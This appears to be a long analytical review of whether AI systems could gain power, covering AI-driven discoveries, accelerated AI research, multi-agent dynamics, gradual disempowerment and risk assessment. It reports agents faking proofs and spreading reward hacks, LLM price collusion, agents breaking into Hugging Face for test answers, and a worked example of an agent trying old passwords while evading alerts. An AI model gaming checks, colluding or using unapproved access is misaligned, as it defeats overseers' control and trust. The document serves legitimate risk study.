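The atomic bomb shows how hard it is to dominate rivals through a new source of power. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, but production was slow at first, and it had only about ten bombs in 1946. The Soviet Union still felt able to blockade West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. It tested one in August 1949, after spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed it details of the American design. American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to use the bomb again, which a misaligned AI system might not share.

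A long construction period doesn't necessarily shorten a lead. If two companies each need two years to build the same factory and the second starts six months later, the first will have the product to itself for six months. But rivals can see a building site, so they may start their own factory sooner, buy up the equipment or ask a court to stop the work. An inventor that needs only software gives them much less warning.

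### Discoveries in crowded fields

Mathematics is a good test of whether large gains remain in fields that many people have already searched, because thousands of able people have worked on its famous problems for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on open problems, sorted into 372 groups, as Häggström (2026) reports in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*.

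One of these papers gave a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's method lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2.

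In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another problem of this rank by the end of the year.

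So people had left a lot undiscovered in a field they had searched hard. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, and Williams suggests that AI models might solve its hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. People may also have been closer to some of these results than it seemed from the headlines. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it.

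The October results gave hardly anyone practical power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications, though he had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas could eventually do useful things with some of them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote in *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) that most of the new algorithms appear to be "galactic", meaning faster only for problems far larger than anyone needs to solve.

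In matrix multiplication, for example, the new method may be slower than the ordinary one even for large tables. With 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the theorem allows the true number of steps to be any fixed multiple of a billion. If that multiple is above 1,000, the ordinary method is quicker. A practical version would be very valuable, since AI systems spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices.

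Finding a new source of power may require AI. The day after OpenAI released the proofs, Aaronson (2026) wrote that no human seemed to have understood more than a few of them, if any. His wife, who had worked for years on one of the problems, couldn't read OpenAI's paper on it without an AI's help. If people continue to need AI to understand such results, whoever runs the best models will have an advantage in applying them, even when they are published.

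Cryptography offers a more direct route to power, because someone who finds a way to break a code doesn't need a factory to use it. In November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that an internal Claude model had found on lattice problems, which underlie new codes designed to resist quantum computers. The attack requires a powerful quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the American standards but expected it to improve.

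The Record reported in December that American officials were urging a faster switch to new codes because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On vitalik.eth.limo, Buterin also mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic curves, which protect many cryptocurrencies. If the rumour is true, breaking a typical 256-bit key might take about 5 × 10²⁵ steps rather than 3 × 10³⁸. Even then, only an organization with enormous computing power could attempt it. A thief who used such an attack on a cryptocurrency might also destroy its value, because owners would rush to sell once they realised their keys were unsafe.

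### AI that improves AI

A discovery about AI could be more useful to a power-seeker than a theorem, because it can speed up further discoveries. AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code. Whether they can also direct research depends partly on how well they choose experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI research. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI advice on what to try. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

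Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the processor time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, had doubled every 14.6 months.

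All eight problems came with a clear, quick score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models in four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The test also didn't measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so if the experts are more original, it didn't show in 40 hours of processor time.

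Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have recently contributed more to AI progress than more computing power has. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. He expects progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

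A company's lead in AI research could compound. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, measured at the pace of research before AI began to help. With its AI's help, A makes two years of progress in one year, while B, whose AI is slightly weaker, makes a year and a half. A is then twelve months ahead, and its next AI may widen the gap further. But the gap will shrink if B hires A's staff, learns its methods or has more processors, or if further improvements become much harder to find.

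METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether something like this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

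The doubling could be a single speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering, rather than the start of a self-reinforcing process. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast with the arrival of this training in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

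METR may have seen evidence that would settle this, but outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

### Work that thinking can't hurry

If thinking takes 80% of the time on a project and physical tests take the other 20%, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would make the project five times as fast. A more intelligent AI would speed it up further only if it could do without some of the tests.

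Medicine requires many of these tests. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Katja Grace anticipated this problem in the AI Impacts review, where she described a possible future in which AI brings a brief golden age of science, with very rapid progress only in fields where thinking was the main obstacle. She gave medicine as an example of a field where it isn't.

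Better AI also depends on machinery and electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use by 2030. But it said delays in connecting them to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting their growth. An AI system might design a much better processor in a week, but it would still need one of the few companies capable of manufacturing it to make it.

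Developing new technology can also take a lot of labour, as Grace's example of the Manhattan Project shows. Copies of an AI system could do much of the research. At the prices in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 10,000 research runs would cost about $2.8 million with Opus 5.5 and $91 million with experts. The runs would take up to 400,000 hours of processor time, or about 17 days on a thousand H100s. AI companies have far more processors than that, so a shortage of researchers need not delay them for long.

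But most people on the Manhattan Project weren't doing research. They built and ran the enormous plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Copies of an AI system could replace the physicists but not the welders, unless somebody also supplied very capable robots. The system could hire people instead, and it might not have to tell them much. Timothy B. Lee argued that workers at an AI's secret arms factory would figure out what they were making, yet most of the Manhattan Project's workers learned about the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. However, the project had a government to guard its sites and censor newspapers, and it still failed to keep out Soviet spies.

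### How long does a lead last?

The leading AI companies are at a similar level in at least some kinds of research. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture, open since the late 1970s, about the limits of algebraic calculation. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Either company may have had its proof for some time, so we can't tell which was first, but neither had a result that the other couldn't find.

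The leading company also changes. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after its models began improving faster in 2024, and Anthropic has since overtaken it. The best models that anyone can download, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind.

These comparisons mostly cover released models, and the companies keep stronger ones to themselves. The Chinese site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, so Anthropic wasn't necessarily far ahead of its closest rival, but both companies may be further ahead of everyone else than their products suggest.

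A lead that comes from a better training method can disappear overnight if the method leaks, because the essential idea may fit on a page. If training a leading model takes relatively little computing power, more groups can use a leaked method. The commenter backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that this would undermine proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing centres. A reply notes that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have needed more computing power.

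Some training methods would be much less useful to a small group. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An AI system that escaped with the technique but had few processors would gain little from it, while a rival company could use it immediately.

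### Who would hold the advantage?

The kind of technology largely determines who could use it and for how long.

| New technology | What its holder would still need | Who could use it best | What would end the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical result | People or AI systems that understand it | Researchers and engineers | Publication or independent discovery |
| Secret way to break a code | Computing power, access to messages or accounts | A state | A switch to new codes |
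| Better way to train AI | Many processors, data | A leading AI developer | Leaks or independent discovery |
| Drug or material | Tests, a factory, often a licence | An established manufacturer | A competing product or an expired patent |
| Weapon | Factories, armed forces | A state | A defence or a rival's copy |

Better training methods seem the most likely to give a lasting lead, because they can help a developer find the next improvement before rivals copy the last one. The developer would benefit first, since it owns the processors. A government could then take much of the advantage by regulating the developer, buying its services or seizing it. A government could also turn a technical lead into military power more easily than a company could, because it already has an army and can keep a large project secret.

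An AI system that devised a better training method would gain much less from it if it had to hide the method from its developer, because it couldn't try the method at scale without using processors that somebody else monitors. It would gain more if it did most of the research itself and people approved work they couldn't fully check. It could then use the developer's processors openly, and might train its successor to share its goals.

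Kaplan writes that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, given how uncertain researchers are about its alignment. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

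## What changes when many AI systems compete?

People could lose much of their power even if no single AI system ever gained much. Suppose the people of a country own all its wealth, worth £10 trillion. Twenty years later, its wealth has grown to £40 trillion, and 1,000 AI systems each control £20 billion that nobody can take back. Each system holds only 0.05% of the total, but together they hold half of it. People's wealth has doubled to £20 trillion, but their share has fallen from 100% to 50%.

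Many AI systems could together gain a lot of power even if each gained only a little. This might happen even if they were fierce rivals and none of them planned it. Evidence that one system would struggle to gain much power therefore doesn't tell us how much many systems could gain together. Bales compares such systems to a plague of locusts, which can strip a field although each insect eats almost nothing. But he sets aside how the systems would affect one another.

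### Why rivalry might protect people

An AI system that tried to rob a bank would threaten every other system with an interest in that bank, and some of them might report the attempt. Bales suggests that if no system had a decisive strategic advantage, people might be able to ally with some AI systems against others.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines a more ambitious version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain about as much influence. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

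Suppose people control 90% of the world's resources and misaligned systems control 10%. If the systems find a better way to invest, people can divide into nine groups, each with as much as the systems have, and each group can invest the same way. On average, people would keep their 90%, just as no bidder in Tullock's contest gains an edge from technology that all bidders have.

The longer people take to copy the AI systems' strategy, the more of their share of resources they lose. If people start with 90% of resources, and theirs grow by 10% a year while the systems' grow by 30%, people's share falls to about 85% after three years and 63% after ten. If people's resources then start growing by 30% a year too, their share stops falling, but they don't regain what they have lost.

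Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI that is as capable as misaligned AI, which would give misaligned systems an advantage people couldn't copy. People are also physically fragile, so an AI system could threaten to release a deadly virus and people couldn't make the same threat in return. And people care about the present, so someone who spends most of their income on living well will gradually lose influence to an agent that invests everything.

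In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an aligned system that respected its owner's mistakes would do worse than a misaligned one that took advantage of them. Christiano replied that the owner could give a much broader instruction, such as to make money and keep her in control of it. She then wouldn't need to understand every investment, but she would still depend on the system to tell her whether she was in control.

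### The comparison with corporations

Companies give some idea of what happens when many powerful organizations pursue goals that differ from other people's. They cause real problems, but people and other organizations mostly keep those problems under control. In the AI Impacts review, Katja Grace compares this with what the standard argument for AI risk implies when applied to corporations. Corporations pursue goals such as profit that don't match human welfare exactly, they can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. The argument therefore implies that they should take control of the future from humanity.

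Grace concludes that the argument must rely on some difference between corporations and AI systems, and that people who make it should state the difference. She mentions that corporations may be easier to restrain because they are made of people, or may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over.

The East India Company shows how powerful a company can become, but it depended on people who could turn against it. By the early nineteenth century it ruled large parts of India and had a private army of about 260,000. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and many of them rebelled in 1857. The British government took over the company's territories the following year. A company run by AI and guarded by robots would not have human soldiers who could rebel or clerks who could leak its plans.

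In other ways, comparing AI systems to companies makes them look stronger than they are. For example, a company is a legal person and an AI system isn't. The history of companies is therefore most reassuring about AI systems that still depend on human workers, customers and courts.

### When the rivals are copies

Rival AI agents may be copies of the same model, whereas rival companies have different staff. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a hidden flaw that makes it steal from its employer whenever it can. If 1,000 agents have this risk independently, about ten will steal and the other 990 will be available to catch them. If all 1,000 are copies with the same flaws, there is a 99% chance that none will steal and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average number that steal is ten in both cases, but copies are far more likely to all steal at once, which would leave no other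 agents to report the thefts.

Agents can also become more alike by learning from one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the "proof". The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Before long, the group appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

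*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to measure how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submitted code and see whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from two of the team experiments.

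| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, which the automatic check had accepted | 94% |

Some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents did so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

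Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one of the team experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

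Not every model followed its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The result may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These agents copied a way to pass a test. They didn't pool resources or gain any control that lasted beyond the task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that AI systems would cooperate to take power, but it does suggest that a thousand agents provide fewer than a thousand independent checks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and reports no evidence so far that any of them tried to stop the others.

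Price-fixing is closer to a gain in power, because sellers who fix prices take money from customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error and couldn't communicate. With two sellers, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly could make. If one program cut its price, the other temporarily did the same, and then both gradually raised their prices again. With four sellers, the figure fell to 56%, so more competition helped customers but didn't end the collusion.

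Language models can collude on prices without long practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly arrived at high prices although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in their instructions greatly affected the prices. In a version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation with several competing businesses, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to agree on prices.

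Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations with one or two local competitors. Profit margins rose only when all the stations in an area seemed to have adopted pricing software, though the researchers had to use changes in the stations' prices to infer which ones had adopted it.

None of these pricing programs gained power for itself, because the extra profit went to the sellers. But the studies show that AI systems working for rivals can act together against everyone else, even when nobody intends it.

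### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if AI systems never worked together to seek power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because these institutions can't work without people.

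Employers need workers, so they pay them, and about 60% of American national income goes to labour. Workers have money to spend, so businesses make things workers want. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced to. These needs gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

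If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them, so even an owner who would rather employ people may feel unable to. As wages shrink relative to the economy, businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

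These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and then replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become permanent. Making each AI system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a system that maximizes a company's profits as intended would still add to the pressure to replace people.

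"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The country with 1,000 AI systems is an example of relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford food or a home.

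Oil-rich countries are a partial test of the argument, because their governments can also raise money without relying on most citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods and didn't find that greater reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently go on serving people whose taxes they no longer need. However, even the richest oil state needs human police, soldiers and officials, and a government with very capable AI might not.

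*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, by examining the mechanisms they rely on. One mechanism that needs more explanation is how power would pass from people to AI systems. If wages disappeared but people owned the AI companies, those owners would still receive the profits and buy things. People who owned nothing could lose almost all their economic power, but it would go to other people. AI systems would gain it only if the owners also lost practical control, perhaps by delegating decisions they could no longer check.

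Grace suggests that people would find it easier to stop a slow loss of control than a sudden one. For example, they could subsidize human work or put AI systems at an economic disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies and countries that did this might fall behind those that didn't. An international agreement could reduce that pressure, but companies that benefited from AI would have a reason to lobby against it.

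Bales describes three kinds of disempowerment that people might suffer in such a process. Domination occurs when AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization.

People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People would then have no say in most of what happened. Relative disempowerment could have a similar result on Earth.

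Bales thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are more likely if AI systems have long-term goals that require vast resources. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on a share purchase in the next minute has little reason to shape civilization. He acknowledges that many systems with modest goals might still shape it together.

Domination by force would require AI systems to fall within a certain range of ability. Weak systems couldn't control people, while extremely strong ones might have nothing to fear from people and no use for their work. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. A system far above it might still take the land people lived on, even if it had no interest in ruling them.

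### Would people and AI systems bargain or fight?

People who saw that they were losing power might fight while they could still win. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines this danger with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. He considers AI systems roughly as powerful as people, because much stronger ones would have little need to bargain.

Suppose the two sides are in dispute over resources worth 1. If they go to war, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a share d. If people's chance of winning is p, they can expect

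p(1 − d)

from a war, and the AI systems can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the full amount, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. For example, if each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting. An equal split would give each of them 0.5.

This reasoning fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein considers such disagreements unusually likely because nobody has ever fought a war like this, and an AI system's test score is weak evidence of how well it would fight. Both sides might also bluff, and people might be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI systems as tools.

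War can also break out when both sides judge their chances correctly, if one is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people and AI systems dispute resources worth 1 in each of two decades. A war now would settle who gets the resources in both decades, but would destroy a fifth of their value. People have an 80% chance of winning now, so they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 from fighting. If they wait ten years, their chance will fall to 20%, and they could expect only 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 from a war over the second decade. The AI systems could then offer them as little as that. Even if the AI systems gave up everything in the first decade, people would get only 1.16 in total, so they would do better to attack now.

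Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.4 and the AI systems 0.6, because the AI systems can expect only 0.32 from a war now. But people can get at most 1 in the first decade, so the AI systems would have to promise them another 0.4 in the second, when nothing would force the AI systems to keep the promise. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60%, people could count on at least 0.48 in the second decade, and peace would be possible. Whether there is a war can therefore depend on how fast people's chance of winning falls.

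Goldstein expects the balance of power between people and AI systems to change rapidly because developers keep training AI with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. Some compromises would also change the balance. AI systems that agreed to let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who agreed to let AI systems improve themselves.

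A war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit. States sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Like Barnett, Goldstein sees trade as a reason for peace. His proposals include measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a clear border with humans.

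All of this treats AI systems as one side in a conflict, although they might have no common government. Goldstein describes how they could form one, starting with strikes against their employers and moving on to shared funds and a police force. To make this harder, he suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they think differently and have trouble coordinating. But these differences could also make peace harder to negotiate. If nobody could speak for a group of 1,000 systems, people might reach an agreement with 900 of them and still not know what the other 100 would do.

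## What should a risk assessment take from this?

A risk assessment has to consider both what an AI system would want and what everyone else would let it get. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021, Carlsmith tried to do this with numbers for existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the argument into six premises about the years before 2070. The table gives his original probabilities, each assuming that the premises above it are true.

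| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on how much power is available? |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand the uses of power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring it | 65% | A little |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | A little |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Partly, since a system with few openings may never misbehave |
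| Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Heavily |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Almost entirely |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Competition for power matters most to the fifth premise. If competition made that premise half as likely, the total would fall to 2.6%. Even if the premise were certain, the total would be only about 13%, because the other five would also have to hold.

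The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. AI agents can now carry out long plans and find software flaws that experts missed, so they arguably already meet Carlsmith's description, and companies have clearly wanted to build them. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping his estimates for the other four gives an overall probability of about 10%.

Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, though he didn't say which premises he had changed. In late 2025 he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Unlike his earlier estimate, this one has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to AI systems that seek power.

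He treated all these numbers as tentative. Using his low and high guesses for each premise, the 2021 total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the result, because people rarely give any single step a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

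### Wanting power and getting it

Evidence that an AI system would seek power doesn't show that it would get any. Carlsmith points out that a system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may have helped to build.

Researchers can learn what a model would do by giving it an opportunity to act and watching what it does, but to learn what it could do, they have to get it to try as hard as it can. In the Zero Energy test, AISI assigned GPT-6.2 Astra the task of breaking into the network, so we can't infer from its twelve successes whether it would ever break into a company unasked.

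A risk assessment should estimate the success rate of the attempts an agent would actually make, because a capable agent chooses its attempts. Estimating the chance of an attempt and the chance of success separately, then multiplying them, can miss this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 openings would work. An agent that tries 100 at random will succeed about five times, while one that can recognise the good openings could succeed 50 times with fewer attempts.

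So far there is little sign of AI systems seeking lasting power. According to *Loss of control*, a 2026 review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, METR noted in May that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of this, or of AI systems trying to undermine human control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after METR's statement, but they seem to have been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

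How much this record should reassure us depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a company's models would seek lasting power. If the company's monitoring would have caught 90% of such models, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would have caught 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour people would catch, so a fall in the number of incidents could mean that models have become safer or more careful to avoid being caught.

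### Six questions about an opening

An assessor can make more progress by examining one route to power at a time. Suppose an AI agent in a company's IT department finds a list of 200 old accounts for renting computing power. If one of the passwords still works, the agent could run programs that nobody has approved. To judge the risk, we would want to know six things:

- **Does an opening exist?** The company may have closed all the accounts years ago.
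- **Would the agent try it?** It might have no use for the computing power, or it might care about the rule against using other people's accounts.
- **Would it succeed?** A correct password may not be enough if the account also requires a code from somebody's phone.
- **How large is the gain?** One account might pay for a single processor or for a thousand.
- **Could the agent keep it?** The gain might last until the next monthly bill.
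- **Would anyone notice?** This affects the other answers, because people who notice an attempt can close the remaining openings.

The same questions apply to a trading account or a minister's office, though answering them would take different evidence. They also show what a frightening result leaves unanswered. If a model guesses a password, that is evidence that an opening existed and that the model could use it, but the gain may be tiny or last only an hour.

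### Two hundred old passwords

Suppose the agent tries all 200 accounts and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attempt also has a 2% chance of setting off an alert, the chance of getting through all 200 unnoticed is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

The agent will therefore probably find a working password and will almost certainly set off an alert. If nobody reads the alerts, its chance of success remains 63%. If the company locks the agent out at the first alert, the agent has to succeed before then. Each attempt is four times as likely to cause an alert as to succeed, so the agent would succeed in time only about 20% of the time.

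One working account might be enough for an agent that wanted to copy a small model to a server outside the company, since closing the account afterwards wouldn't delete the copy. An agent that needed five working accounts would have only about a 0.35% chance of finding that many, even if nobody ever read the alerts.

These figures change if the attempts all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose the company resets all its old passwords once a year, and there is a 0.5% chance that it forgot. Then either every password works or none does, so the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 0.5%. But if the agent gets in, it gets all 200 accounts. Detection can also depend on a single cause. If there is a 2% chance that anyone switched the alert system on, the agent has a 98% chance of trying every account unnoticed.

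Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For example, the company might be equally likely to be careful, in which case no password works, or careless, in which case each has a 1% chance of working. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one success is now 43%. An assessor who knows only the average can't tell these cases apart, so it helps to find out whether the attempts rely on the same weakness and whether one faulty monitor could miss them all.

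### When safety depends on AI systems not trying

A company can recover from losing a few accounts. Carlsmith would call this a local vulnerability, because even a successful attempt to take them wouldn't seriously threaten humanity's control of its future. He calls a situation a "global vulnerability" if people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it, because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed, or because of some mix of the two.

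Global vulnerability may never lead to a catastrophe, but it leaves people dependent on their safeguards. Carlsmith describes a more worrying case, in which people know that an AI system could get past their security and rely on its motives to keep it from doing so.

Competition can prevent any single AI system from dominating and still leave people vulnerable. Suppose company A's model could take over only with help from company B's. If the companies train their models very differently, B's model may keep obeying people when A's does not, but similar training methods may leave both models with the same fault. Both models might stop obeying people without cooperating with each other.

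Carlsmith thinks AI development is probably heading for global vulnerability of some kind, because restricting a superintelligent agent will likely take a lot of work by other powerful AI systems. People could rely less on those systems by using simpler tools for some of the work, such as a program that checks code for hidden weaknesses, which doesn't need long-term goals. An assessor should therefore ask both how likely the main safeguards are to fail and what would still protect people if they did.

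### How strong does the case need to be?

Thorstad thinks that people who warn about power-seeking AI make too few assumptions. He argues that they need to specify what they mean by power, since an agent that wants to be better able to achieve its goals might only want to save the whales. They also need to make assumptions about how a system works, how it learns and how it was trained. Without these, in his view, they can't show that it would seek power in any troubling way.

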